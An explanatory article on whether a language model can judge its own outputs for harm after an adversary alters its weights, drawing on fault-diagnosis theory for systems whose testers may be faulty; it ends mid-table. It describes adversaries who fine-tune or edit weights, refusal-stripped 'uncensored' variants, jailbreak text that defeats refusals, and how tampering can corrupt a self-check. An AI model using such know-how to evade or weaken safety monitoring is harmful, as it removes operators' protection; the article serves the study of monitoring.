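# Can a language model be trusted to judge its own outputs after an adversary has altered its weights?

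## What does it mean for a model to judge its own outputs, and who can change its weights?

Self-classification means using a language model to decide whether its own outputs are harmful. The operator of a chatbot or an AI agent asks the model to judge what it has just written, and software blocks the output if the model classifies it as harmful. The appeal is mostly low cost, since the model is already running and nobody has to train a second system or read every output by hand. But the method assumes that the model is working properly when it judges. If an adversary has altered the model to make it produce harmful text, the same alteration may have damaged its judgment, and the check would then fail just when it is needed. Computer engineers began studying a similar problem in the 1960s, in systems whose parts test one another even though any of the testers may be faulty.

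### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a program that takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it multiplies and adds by as it processes the text. Training sets these numbers, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A model uses the same set of weights for everything it does, including writing outputs and judging them.

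Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of examples, usually to fit it to a task or a style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If Φ₀ stands for the original weights, the result is Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size that occurs in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold about 98,000.

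For GPT-3, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Whoever trains such an adapter can also add BA into W₀ and discard B and A. The merged model has the same size, layout and speed as the original, so a recipient who has no copy of the original to compare it with cannot tell from these properties that anyone has altered it.

An adversary can change a model by fine-tuning it or, if they have the weights file, by editing the numbers directly. In either case, the *base model* is the model before the change and the *altered model* is the model after it.

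### The procedure, and what counts as "itself"

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a judge as one model combined with one judging prompt. In self-classification, the judging model is the same model that wrote the output. The model first answers a user's request, and software then copies the answer into a fixed judging prompt. The prompt in Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), *LLM Self Defense*, asked whether the text contained harmful content and told the model to reply yes or no. The model processes the judging prompt as it would any other and writes a verdict. Ordinary software then reads the verdict and acts on it. In the system that Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, the user gets the answer if the verdict is favourable and a refusal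 if it is not.

Brown and colleagues also varied what the judge sees. It can see only the user's request, which saves computation because the model never has to answer a flagged request. It can see only the answer, which keeps the user's wording away from the judge. Or it can see both. In every version, the software follows the verdict and has no way to check it, so it lets the request or answer through on any verdict of "harmless", even an unreliable one.

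A model can judge its output within the conversation that produced it, or in a new conversation that contains only the output and the judging prompt. The weights are the same either way, but the verdicts differ. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and computer actions in both settings. In their test on code, ratings from a new conversation separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. It fell to 0.92 when the rating came later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when the model wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch barely changed the ratings. The model's leniency toward its own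 work comes from the position of the text in the conversation, and an operator can largely avoid it by asking for the rating in a new one.

Neither starting a new conversation nor running a second copy of the same weights on another machine removes a fault in the weights. Given the same prompt, both copies compute the same probabilities for the next word, apart from rounding. A second copy of an altered model is therefore not an independent check for tampering.

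Altering one model's weights does not change a judge that has different weights. That judge may be another developer's model, or a copy of the base model that the operator stored before the adversary gained access. Whether it deserves trust also depends on other conditions, including that the adversary cannot reach it. The literature does not consistently distinguish this arrangement from a model judging its own outputs. Phute and colleagues call their judge "another instance" of a model, and what Brown and colleagues call self-evaluation includes tests in which GPT-4 judged the outputs of Vicuna, a small open model.

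### Three adversaries

How much a verdict can be worth depends on what the adversary was able to touch.

The weakest adversary can only write prompts, such as a chatbot user who presents a forbidden request as a scene from a novel. Brown and colleagues assume an adversary of this kind, with unlimited queries but no access to the weights. The judge may receive hostile text, but it is still the model that the developer built and tested.

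A *data-only adversary* chooses the examples on which somebody else fine-tunes the model. Some AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. For example, a shop uploads a few thousand old exchanges with customers, the company trains a private version of its model on them, and the shop uses that version over the internet. An adversary can use the same service but upload a different file. The company still runs the training, holds the weights and can inspect the file, and the adversary can change the weights only in ways that training on examples allows. It is hard to say in advance how much this restriction rules out.

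A *write-access adversary* can set the weights to any values before handing the model over. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this power over their copy, and hobbyists often use it to remove a model's tendency to refuse and publish the result as an "uncensored" variant. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used such a variant of the open model GLM-4.7-Flash for a legitimate purpose, writing test material for its benchmark. The adversarial case differs only in what the next person believes about the model. For example, a small firm might download what it thinks is a popular model with a useful adaptation, and install it with the model's own verdict as the safety check. This adversary can do everything the data-only adversary can, and can also train or edit the model specifically to change how it responds to judging prompts.

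### How well intact models judge

Two error rates describe a judge. For example, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, had the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 label 624 responses from other models, and one author read all 624 without seeing DeepSeek's labels.

| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 363 | 3 | 366 |
| Safe responses | 6 | 252 | 258 |

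The true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, here 363 of 366, or 99.2%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake, here 6 of 258, or 2.3%. Both rates are needed to evaluate a judge, because one that flags every response has a perfect true-positive rate. The rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. With an older set of judging instructions, the same DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 30 of the harmful responses and flagged 29 of the safe ones.

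When harmful outputs are rare, even a false-positive rate of 2.3% can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that one output in a thousand is harmful. Among 100,000 outputs, this judge would catch about 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 2,300 harmless ones. Operators therefore care about what share of harmful outputs a judge catches at a false-positive rate they can tolerate.

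Early studies of self-classification gave encouraging figures. Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 benign responses from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and had the models judge them. GPT-3.5 flagged 98% of its own harmful responses and none of its benign ones. Llama 2 flagged 98% of its harmful responses and 9% of its benign ones, but the latter figure rose to 42% when the question came before the text instead of after it. The samples were small enough that one miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of around one in ten. The researchers had also picked Llama 2's harmful responses by hand for being explicit.

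Brown and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and attached text optimised to defeat a model's refusals. Without a judge, Vicuna complied with 95% of them. When a second language model acted as a judge and screened the requests, none got through. On plain harmless requests, the four language models they tested as judges raised false alarms at most 2% of the time. When the attacker also targeted the judge, some harmful requests got through, but fewer than with no judge.

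Prompted models have since become a common choice for this kind of work, as Martin and Roger (2026) note in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* The broadest recent comparison, *BELLS-O*, covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a judging prompt. The best general-purpose models and specialised classifiers detected 93 to 96% of harmful content at low false-positive rates. However, the benchmark leaves out borderline cases, and detection is worse on less clear-cut material. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) let each model flag at most 5% of safe items. Under that limit, GLM-5.3-Flash, the general-purpose model with the best overall score on responses at its default setting, caught only 48.3% of harmful responses. This is partly because reasoning models tend to report near-certainty that an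 item is harmful or safe, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. The dedicated classifier that Ovalle and colleagues built caught 93.2%, though on their own benchmark and under their own policy.

Other tests gave similar results. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested small models such as Llama-3.1-8B among others, found that general-purpose models raised false alarms on 32.9% of harmless items on average. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are generally poor judges of unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit material such as violence. Overall, the evidence suggests that good intact models now recognise plain harm almost every time but still struggle with contested cases.

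### Why the figures stop at the base model

All of these rates describe particular weights with a particular prompt. If the weights change, the model is in effect a new judge, and nobody has measured its error rates. Related evidence suggests that even a modest amount of fine-tuning could change them considerably. Guan and colleagues trained three models to prefer safe answers and then fine-tuned them on 20,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. After the second round, the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests posed through one well-known jailbreak prompt rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. The experiment tested what the models wrote, not how they judged, but it shows that safety behaviour can wear away even when nobody is trying to remove it.

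Martin and Roger observed verdicts directly after using LoRA to train Qwen3 models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Much of the effect was good, and the models also got better at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents. But when the researchers showed a trained model similar conversations and asked whether the user was French, it kept answering yes to the harmful ones, as if the question had not changed. It had answered correctly before training. So a judging prompt that works on the base model may not work on a fine-tuned one. General tests of ability did not reveal this problem. After cyber-harm training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.856 on a test of following instructions, against 0.854 before, and 0.596 on a broad test of knowledge, against 0.595 before.

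Martin and Roger were trying to make a better judge, whereas an adversary chooses an alteration for the harm it does. In self-classification, the same model writes the output and judges it, so the alteration affects both. The 98% that GPT-3.5 achieved in 2023 and the 96% that the best systems achieved in 2026 are averages over outputs and verdicts from weights that nobody had tampered with. They don't guarantee a minimum true-positive rate for an altered model, which could be far lower on the outputs that the adversary wanted to get through.

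## What has been proved about machines that test each other when any tester may be faulty?

In the 1960s, computers were becoming too complex for engineers to track down every fault by hand. One remedy was to let the parts of a machine test one another, but a broken part can give a wrong test result. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) worked out how much an engineer can conclude from such tests when any tester may be faulty. Most earlier work had dealt with a single fault, but they allowed several at once. They expected the next computers to consist of single chips with several hundred components each, which nobody could take apart but could test their neighbours. The journal version, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967), started the field of system-level diagnosis.

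### The model

The model divides a system into n units. A unit is the smallest part that counts as faulty or fault-free as a whole, such as a processor or a chip. The designer decides in advance which unit tests which. Each test runs in one direction, so unit 1 may test unit 2 even if unit 2 never tests unit 1. The result is 0 if the tester finds the other unit fault-free and 1 if it finds the other unit faulty. If aᵢⱼ is the result when unit i tests unit j, then:

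- aᵢⱼ = 0 if units i and j are both fault-free;
- aᵢⱼ = 1 if unit i is fault-free and unit j is faulty;
- aᵢⱼ can be either 0 or 1 if unit i is faulty, whatever the state of unit j.

A fault-free tester is always right, but a faulty tester's results are arbitrary, so they can't be corrected by reversing them. Several faulty units may even happen to produce results that are fully consistent with each other. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, point out that computer scientists now call such faults Byzantine. The 1960s model did not assume malice, but its guarantees hold for every result a faulty unit could give, so they cover a sabotaged unit as well as a broken one. Other researchers have studied narrower assumptions about faulty testers.

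The *syndrome* is the full set of test results. A system is *t-diagnosable* if, whenever at most t units are faulty, an observer can identify every faulty unit from the syndrome. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a system is not t-diagnosable if even one possible syndrome leaves the observer unsure, however rarely that syndrome occurs.

### A ring of five units

Preparata and colleagues illustrate the model with five units in a ring, where each unit tests the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. If only unit 1 is faulty, units 2, 3 and 4 each test a fault-free neighbour and report 0, while unit 5 tests unit 1 and reports 1. Unit 1's result on unit 2 could be either value, written x. Listed in order from unit 2's test, the results form the syndrome 0001x.

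If a different unit is faulty, the same pattern appears but starts elsewhere on the ring. The observer looks for three 0s in a row followed by a 1. The unit that received that 1 is faulty, whatever the value of x, so the ring is 1-diagnosable.

Two faults are harder to diagnose than one. The table compares the test results possible when only unit 1 is faulty with those possible when units 1 and 2 are both faulty.

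| Test | Only unit 1 faulty | Units 1 and 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 tests unit 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Unit 2 tests unit 3 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Unit 3 tests unit 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 tests unit 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 5 tests unit 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the results, from top to bottom, are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, they fit both columns. The observer knows that unit 1 is faulty but cannot tell whether unit 2 is faulty too, because only unit 1 tests unit 2. The ring is therefore not 2-diagnosable.

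### Why the faulty units must be a minority

Adding more tests to the ring would help, but no number of tests is enough if too many units are faulty. Theorem 1 of the 1966 report states that a t-diagnosable system must have at least 2t + 1 units. With that many units, some arrangement of tests always works. The system needs at least three units to find one faulty unit, and at least 21 to find ten.

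To see why fewer units are not enough, take four units, of which two may be faulty. Divide them into two pairs, P₁ and P₂, and let every unit test every other. If P₁ is the faulty pair, the units in P₂ report 0 on each other and 1 on both units in P₁. The results from P₁ are arbitrary, so its units could also report 0 on each other and 1 on both units in P₂. If P₂ is the faulty pair instead, the units in P₁ must report 0 on each other and 1 on both units in P₂, and P₂ may again do the reverse. Both cases can produce the same syndrome, so no method of analysis can tell which pair is faulty.

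The same argument works whenever n is at most 2t, since the units then split into two groups of at most t. The definition of t-diagnosable covers every possible syndrome, including neat patterns like this one that faults from ordinary wear would rarely produce.

For the other direction, suppose that n is at least 2t + 1 and that every unit tests every other. The proof uses loops in which each unit reports 0 on the next and the last reports 0 on the first. If one unit in such a loop is fault-free, its 0 is correct, so the next unit is also fault-free, and so on around the loop. The units in a loop are therefore either all fault-free or all faulty. Since at most t units are faulty, every unit in a loop of t + 1 units is fault-free.

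Such a loop always exists because at least t + 1 units are fault-free, and they all test one another and report 0. Once the observer has found a loop of that size, the test results from any unit in it show which other units are faulty, because every unit in the loop is reliable and tests all the others directly.

For example, if two of five units are faulty, they might report 0 on each other and 1 on the other three. The observer then sees one loop of two units and one of three. The smaller loop could be entirely faulty, but the larger one must contain a working unit because only two units are faulty.

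### How many testers each unit needs

A system of five units in which every unit tests every other has 20 tests. A designer can use fewer, but Theorem 2 shows that in a t-diagnosable system, at least t other units must test each unit.

Suppose that fewer than t units test some unit u, and that all of these testers are faulty. Their results on u are then arbitrary. Whether or not u is also faulty, there are at most t faults, so the observer has to consider both cases. If u is faulty, its own test results are arbitrary too, and may match those that a fault-free u would give. The syndrome can therefore be the same in both cases, and the observer can't tell whether u is faulty.

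It follows that a t-diagnosable system of n units needs at least n × t tests, or ten for five units and two faults. Preparata and colleagues found designs that need only this many. In one, 2t + 1 units are arranged in a circle and each tests the next t units. With five units, unit 1 tests units 2 and 3, unit 2 tests units 3 and 4, and so on. This resolves the ambiguity in the simple ring, because unit 5 now tests unit 2 as well as unit 1.

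The general proof again uses loops. If a run of fewer than t faulty units interrupts the circle, the fault-free unit just before the run also tests the fault-free unit just after it. The fault-free units therefore still form a loop of 0s with at least t + 1 members, and together they test every faulty unit.

In the remaining case, all t faulty units are side by side. The other t + 1 units then form a chain, each reporting 0 on the next. If the last unit in the chain were faulty, the one before it would have reported a wrong 0 and would be faulty too, and so on back to the start, giving t + 1 faults, one more than the limit. So the last unit is fault-free, and it tests all t faulty units directly.

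### When two sets of faults look the same

Both impossibility proofs use two different sets of faulty units that can produce the same syndrome. In general, an observer can always tell two possible faulty sets apart from the syndrome if, and only if, some unit outside both sets tests a unit in exactly one of them. Liu, Hu and Gao (2018), in *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes*, credit Dahbura and Masson with the version of this criterion for whole systems. Engineers still use it, for example in *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026).

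For one half of the proof, suppose that unit u is outside both sets and tests unit v, which is in F₁ but not in F₂. Unit u is fault-free whichever set is the faulty one, so its result is correct. That result is 1 if F₁ is the faulty set and 0 if F₂ is, so it rules out one of the two.

Now suppose that no such test exists. Then it is possible to build one syndrome that fits both sets:

- Units outside both sets test only units that are in both sets or in neither, so their correct results are the same in either case.
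- Units in both sets are faulty in either case, so any results will do.
- Units in F₁ alone are fault-free if F₂ is the faulty set, and must then give correct results. If F₁ is the faulty set, their results are arbitrary and may be exactly the same ones.
- The same holds, the other way round, for units in F₂ alone.

Theorems 1 and 2 are special cases. When two groups of at most t units make up the whole system, no unit is outside both groups to separate them. When fewer than t units test u, all of its testers may be in both groups, so no outside unit tests it.

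The criterion also implies that a unit's test of itself is useless in this model. A test can distinguish F₁ from F₂ only if the tester is outside both sets and the tested unit is in one of them, and a unit testing itself can't meet both conditions.

### What Hakimi and Amin added

Theorems 1 and 2 give conditions that every t-diagnosable system must meet, but a system can meet both without being t-diagnosable, as two systems of three units show. Each system has three tests, and every unit has exactly one tester, so both systems meet both conditions for coping with one fault.

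In one system, the units form a ring in which unit 1 tests unit 2, unit 2 tests unit 3 and unit 3 tests unit 1. This system is 1-diagnosable. For any two units that might be the faulty one, the third tests one of them, and the result shows which is faulty.

In the other system, units 1 and 2 test each other, unit 1 also tests unit 3, and unit 3 tests neither of them. Suppose units 1 and 2 each report 1 on the other, and unit 1 reports 0 on unit 3. Either unit 1 or unit 2 could be faulty. Unit 3 may be working, but it provides no test results that could show which of them is at fault.

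Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that the two conditions are enough if no two units test each other. This gives a simpler proof for the circular design with 2t + 1 units, where each unit tests the next t units and is tested by the other t, so no two units test each other.

They also solved the general case, in which mutual tests are allowed. Their theorem keeps the two original conditions and adds a third, which requires that for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, every group of n − 2t + p units must, between them, test more than p units outside the group. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies the full theorem to self-driving cars, where modules that estimate the car's position from satellite signals, cameras and laser scans can check one another.

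The criterion for telling fault sets apart shows why the third condition is necessary. Suppose a group X of n − 2t + p units tests only p units outside itself, called Y. The remaining 2t − 2p units, which X never tests, can be split into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, of t − p units each. The faulty units might be Y together with Z₁, or Y together with Z₂, and either way there are t of them. Only the units in X are outside both sets, and X tests nothing in Z₁ or Z₂, so an observer cannot always tell which half is faulty. If X tests fewer than p outside units, the same argument works after adding untested units to Y until it has p.

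In the failing system of three units, t is 1 and p can only be 0, so the condition requires every unit to test at least one other, but unit 3 tests none. So a system needs enough fault-free units, and their tests also have to reach the units in doubt.

### Finding one fault at a time

So far, the observer has had to find every faulty unit from one syndrome. Preparata and colleagues call this one-step diagnosis. They also studied sequential diagnosis, in which the observer has to find at least one faulty unit. A technician repairs or replaces it, the units run their tests again, and the process repeats until no faults remain.

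In the ring of five, for example, the observer cannot identify two faulty units in one step but can always identify one of them. The observer looks for two 0s followed by a 1. If the unit that reported the 1 were faulty, the unit before it would have passed a faulty unit and so be faulty too, as would the one before that. That would make three faults, and at most two are allowed. The 1 is therefore correct, and the unit that received it is faulty. A similar argument covers the syndromes without this pattern. Duarte and colleagues write that two faults in this ring make it impossible to tell which unit is faulty, but that is true only of identifying both at once.

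*On the Computational Complexity of System Diagnosis* (Fujiwara and Kinoshita, 1978) distinguishes one-step from sequential diagnosis using the list, for each syndrome, of every set of at most t units that could be the faulty ones. One-step diagnosis requires that the list never has more than one entry. Sequential diagnosis allows several, but if there is a fault, all the entries must have at least one unit in common. In the ambiguous ring, the entries are {1} and {1, 2}, so unit 1 is certainly faulty. In the proof with two equal halves, the two sets have no unit in common, which is why sequential diagnosis also needs at least 2t + 1 units.

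It can manage with far fewer tests, however. Preparata and colleagues give an example with 14 units, of which up to six may be faulty. One-step diagnosis would need at least 84 tests, but their sequential design needs only 24. It arranges the units in a ring and has ten further units test one chosen unit, which then has 11 testers in all. The observer counts how many of the 11 report 1:

- If more than six do, the chosen unit is faulty. Otherwise more than six testers would be wrong, and therefore faulty.
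- If fewer than six do, the chosen unit is fault-free. At least six testers have passed it, and if it were faulty, they would be faulty too, which would make seven faults.
- If exactly six do, then either those six testers are faulty or the chosen unit and the other five testers are. In both cases, all six faults are among these 12 units, so the remaining two are fault-free.

Unless the chosen unit is faulty, the observer now knows at least one fault-free unit. From that unit, they follow the ring until they reach a 1. Every unit up to and including the tester that reported the 1 is fault-free, so the unit it tested is faulty.

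A ring with no extra tests also works if it is large enough. The observer cuts it into stretches, each a run of 0s (possibly empty) followed by a single 1. Each stretch contains at least one faulty unit, because a fault-free unit never reports 1 on another fault-free unit. If the last unit in the longest stretch were fault-free, every other unit in that stretch would be faulty. In a large enough ring, those units plus at least one faulty unit from each of the other stretches would total more than t, so the last unit must be faulty. The table compares the smallest possible one-step designs with the sizes at which Preparata and colleagues proved that a plain ring is enough.

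| Faults allowed (t) | One-step: units | One-step: tests | Sequential ring: units | Sequential ring: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 55 | 13 | 13 |
| 6 | 13 | 78 | 17 | 17 |
| 7 | 15 | 105 | 21 | 21 |

The gap matters in large computers, where each processor usually has direct links to only a few others. In a square grid of 10,000 processors, a corner processor has two neighbours, so by Theorem 2 one-step diagnosis is guaranteed to work only if at most two processors are faulty. In *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*, Ahlswede and Aydinian (2007) proved that sequential diagnosis can handle at least 2√N − 3 faults, rounded up, in any connected network of N processors whose neighbours test each other, which is 197 faults for this grid.

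The method takes longer because each round of tests may reveal only a few of the faults. It also depends on repairs that work. Ahlswede and Aydinian note that researchers usually assume, without saying so, that no new faults appear during the process.

### The observer who is never faulty

Preparata and colleagues do not specify who reads the syndrome. Whoever does must collect the test results, know which unit tests which, and work out which units are faulty. A unit that did this might itself be faulty, and its conclusion would then be no more reliable than its test results.

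Later writers state the assumption explicitly. Duarte, Ziwich and Albini (2011) explain in *A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis* that an "external entity" processes the syndrome. They also describe a related model in which a central observer that "never fails" compares the outputs of different units. Thulasiraman and Su write in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* that most algorithms in the field assume "a single highly reliable supervisory node".

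The results also have to reach this observer intact. In the ring of five, suppose unit 1 is faulty and happens to report 0. The only 1 in the syndrome then comes from unit 5. If a bad connection turns that 1 into a 0, the observer sees only 0s and concludes that the whole system is working.

The observer may also have to do a lot of computing. For one-step diagnosis in a t-diagnosable system, Antonante and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time grows as n to the power of 2.5, which is fast enough for a moving car. Sequential diagnosis can be much harder. Fujiwara and Kinoshita proved that, for an arbitrary arrangement of tests, finding even one unit that is certainly faulty is as hard as the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. For a single ring, the time grows only in proportion to the number of units.

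Some methods reduce the number of tests by giving the observer more work. In adaptive diagnosis, the observer chooses each new test based on earlier results. The 2011 survey by Duarte and colleagues describes a version that needs at most (n − 1) + t(t + 1) tests. For 13 units and six faults, that is at most 54 tests, compared with 78 when the designer fixes all the tests in advance.

The observer also has to know the limit t and cannot infer it from the syndrome. If every result in the ring of five is 0, either all five units are fault-free or all five are faulty. Only the assumption that at most t units are faulty rules out the second possibility, and that assumption requires outside knowledge, such as how often the units fail. If each of the five units independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that more than two are faulty is about one in 100,000. That figure does not apply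 if a single event, such as a power surge, can damage all five together.

Later engineers removed the central observer. In 1980, Kuhl and Reddy introduced a distributed method in which the units pass test results to one another and each fault-free unit works out the diagnosis itself. In a 1984 version by Hosseini, Kuhl and Reddy, a fault-free unit accepts results from a neighbour only after testing that neighbour and finding it fault-free, so reliable results travel along chains of fault-free units. Thulasiraman and Su explain that this works if at least t + 1 other units test each unit, one more than Theorem 2 requires.

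Every fault-free unit then reaches the correct diagnosis, but a faulty unit may still report anything. Someone outside the system who asks only one unit may pick a faulty one. Asking all the units and taking the majority answer is safe if there are at least 2t + 1 units and no more than t are faulty, but this still relies on someone outside the system to count the answers correctly.

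## How much is the verdict of a faulty tester worth?

The requirement of 2t + 1 units comes from assuming that a faulty tester can report anything. *A New System-Level Approach to Diagnosability* (Havlicsek and Meyer, 1982) points out that earlier conditions for diagnosis all depend on the assumed relationship between faults and test results. Some engineers thought that assuming arbitrary results was too pessimistic for real hardware. Milder assumptions can cut the number of units needed by almost half.

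### Testers that cannot hide a fault

In *A theory of diagnosability of digital systems*, Barsi, Grandoni and Maestrini (1976) changed one entry in the original model so that a faulty tester always reports a faulty unit as faulty.

| Tester | Tested unit | Arbitrary-result rule | Barsi rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-free | Fault-free | 0 | 0 |
| Fault-free | Faulty | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty | Fault-free | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
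| Faulty | Faulty | 0 or 1 | 1 |

In the last column, a faulty unit never receives a 0, so a single 0 proves that the tested unit is fault-free, even if the tester is faulty.

Suppose every unit tests every other and at least two units are fault-free. Each fault-free unit receives a 0 from another fault-free unit, while each faulty unit receives only 1s. The observer can therefore mark every unit that received a 0 as fault-free and the rest as faulty. If at most t units are faulty, this works for any system of n ≥ t + 2 units, because at least two of them must be fault-free.

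One unit fewer, t + 1, is not enough, because only one of them might be fault-free. That unit reports 1 on all the others, the faulty units report 1 on one another, and they may also report 1 on the fault-free unit. Every result is then 1, so any of the units could be the fault-free one.

Under the Barsi rule, a system needs 12 units instead of 21 to find ten faulty ones, and the working units no longer have to be a majority. The proof with two equal groups no longer works, because the members of a faulty group would report each other as faulty.

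The Barsi rule reduces the number of units needed, but each unit still needs at least t testers. In the ring of five, for example, only unit 1 tests unit 2. If unit 1 is faulty and reports 0, unit 2 must be fault-free under the rule. But a faulty unit 1 may report 1 whether or not unit 2 is faulty, and then the observer can't tell which is the case.

With fewer tests, a working unit may not receive any 0s, so the observer has to reason further. Meyer (1983), in *A Diagnosis Algorithm for the BGM System Level Fault Model*, starts with the units that have received a 0. Any unit that one of them fails is faulty, and so is any unit that fails one of them. For each remaining unit, the observer supposes that it is fault-free and counts how many other remaining units would then have to be faulty. If the count exceeds t, the unit is faulty. A last step uses the arrangement of tests to settle any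 remaining cases.

### Why hardware might obey the rule

To test a processor, the tester gives it many inputs and compares each response with the expected one. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, by Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, explains that with enough inputs, at least one response from a faulty processor will probably fail to match, even if the tester is faulty too. The tester would have to miss every wrong response to pass the processor.

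Suppose a faulty unit gives 20 wrong responses, and a broken tester has a 50% chance of accepting each one, independently. The chance that it accepts all 20, and so passes the unit, is about one in a million. But a single error by the tester is enough to fail a working unit. *Diagnosis of Systems with Asymmetric Invalidation* (Holt and Smith, 1981) similarly assumes that a faulty unit may cause tests on good units to fail but cannot cause tests on faulty units to pass.

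The argument depends on how the tester is broken. In *System-Level Hybrid Fault Diagnosability with General Test Invalidation*, Nikolova (1991) notes that a fault in the part that compares responses can make a tester give the same verdict every time. If that part is stuck on "match", the tester passes every faulty unit, however many inputs the test contains. The Barsi rule is therefore a claim about which faults are likely, and it holds best for units that run long tests and have no single part that decides the verdict.

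### Which mistakes make a majority necessary

When a faulty tester tests a fault-free unit, it might always report 0, always report 1 or be unpredictable. The same three options exist when it tests a faulty unit, which gives nine possible rules. Nikolova worked out how many units each rule requires if every unit tests every other. The nine results depend on the answers to two questions about what a faulty tester can do.

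| Can it fail a working unit? | Can it pass a faulty unit? | Units needed | For ten faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2t + 1 | 21 |
| Yes | No | t + 2 | 12 |
| No | Yes | t + 1 | 11 |
| No | No | t | 10 |

The third row is the mirror image of the Barsi rule. If faulty testers never fail a working unit, every 1 proves that the tested unit is faulty, and one working unit is enough to expose all the faulty ones. In the last row every tester is always right, so the observer will find out even if all the units are faulty.

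The first row includes testers that are wrong every time. The observer could reverse their results if it knew which testers these were, but it doesn't. If half the units are always wrong, the system again splits into two equal groups that report each other as faulty. A majority of working units becomes necessary only when faulty units can both report working units as faulty and report one another as working.

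### Accepting a list of suspects

The other way to relax the requirements is to accept a less precise diagnosis. A. D. Friedman introduced t/s-diagnosability in 1975. *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems* (Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal, 1994) defines a system as t/s-diagnosable if, whenever at most t units are faulty, the observer can use any resulting syndrome to confine the faulty units to a set of at most s units. The set contains every faulty unit but may also contain some working ones. This suits a technician who is willing to replace some working parts to make sure every faulty one is removed.

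The ring of five shows the effect under the arbitrary-result rule. Suppose that at most two units are faulty, that unit 5 reports 1 on unit 1, that unit 2 reports 1 on unit 3, and that the other three results are 0. Two explanations fit:

- Units 1 and 2 are faulty. Unit 2's accusation against unit 3 is then false.
- Units 1 and 3 are faulty. Unit 2's accusation is then correct, and unit 1 happened to be right about unit 2.

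The observer can't choose between them, but units 4 and 5 are fault-free in both. Replacing units 1, 2 and 3 removes every fault, though it also discards one working unit. Checking the other syndromes in the same way shows that replacing three units is always enough, so the ring is 2/3-diagnosable. It uses five tests, whereas identifying two faulty units exactly takes at least ten.

The savings can also be large when s equals t. Das and colleagues cite designs that need only about (t + 1)/2 tests per unit instead of t, or five instead of nine for nine faults. In existing networks, the same links can handle more faults if the observer only has to confine them to a set. *Diagnosabilities of Regular Networks* (Chang, Chang and Chen, 2004) gives figures for the hypercube, a common layout for parallel computers. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 processors, each linked to ten others. If linked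 processors test each other, the observer can identify up to ten faulty processors exactly, or confine up to 18 faulty ones to a set of 18 processors.

Such a system can be wrong even when nothing is broken. In *Correct Diagnosis of Almost All Faulty Units in a Multiprocessor System*, Thulasiraman, Das and colleagues give the example of adding one unit that no other unit tests. The observer can never clear that unit, so it remains a suspect. They propose also requiring that the system can identify any single fault exactly, which lets the observer confirm when no unit is faulty.

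Friedman's relaxation still requires most units to be fault-free. If the units split into two equal groups and each group's tests report the other as faulty, any unit could be faulty, and a list of suspects that includes the whole system is useless. Das and colleagues note that a t/(t + 1)-diagnosable system still needs at least 2t + 1 units, except in trivial cases where the list may include every unit.

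### Using known failure rates

A limit on the number of faults treats all units alike, although some parts fail far more often than others. Maheshwari and Hakimi used a limit on probability instead in *On Models for Diagnosable Systems and Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis* (1976). The designer chooses a threshold, and the system must correctly identify every set of faulty units whose probability is above it. If each unit i fails independently with probability pᵢ, the probability that exactly the units in set F are faulty is the product of pᵢ for the units in F and 1 − pᵢ for the rest.

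For example, suppose that unit A fails once in 1,000 cases and that units B and C each fail once in ten.

| Faulty units | Probability |
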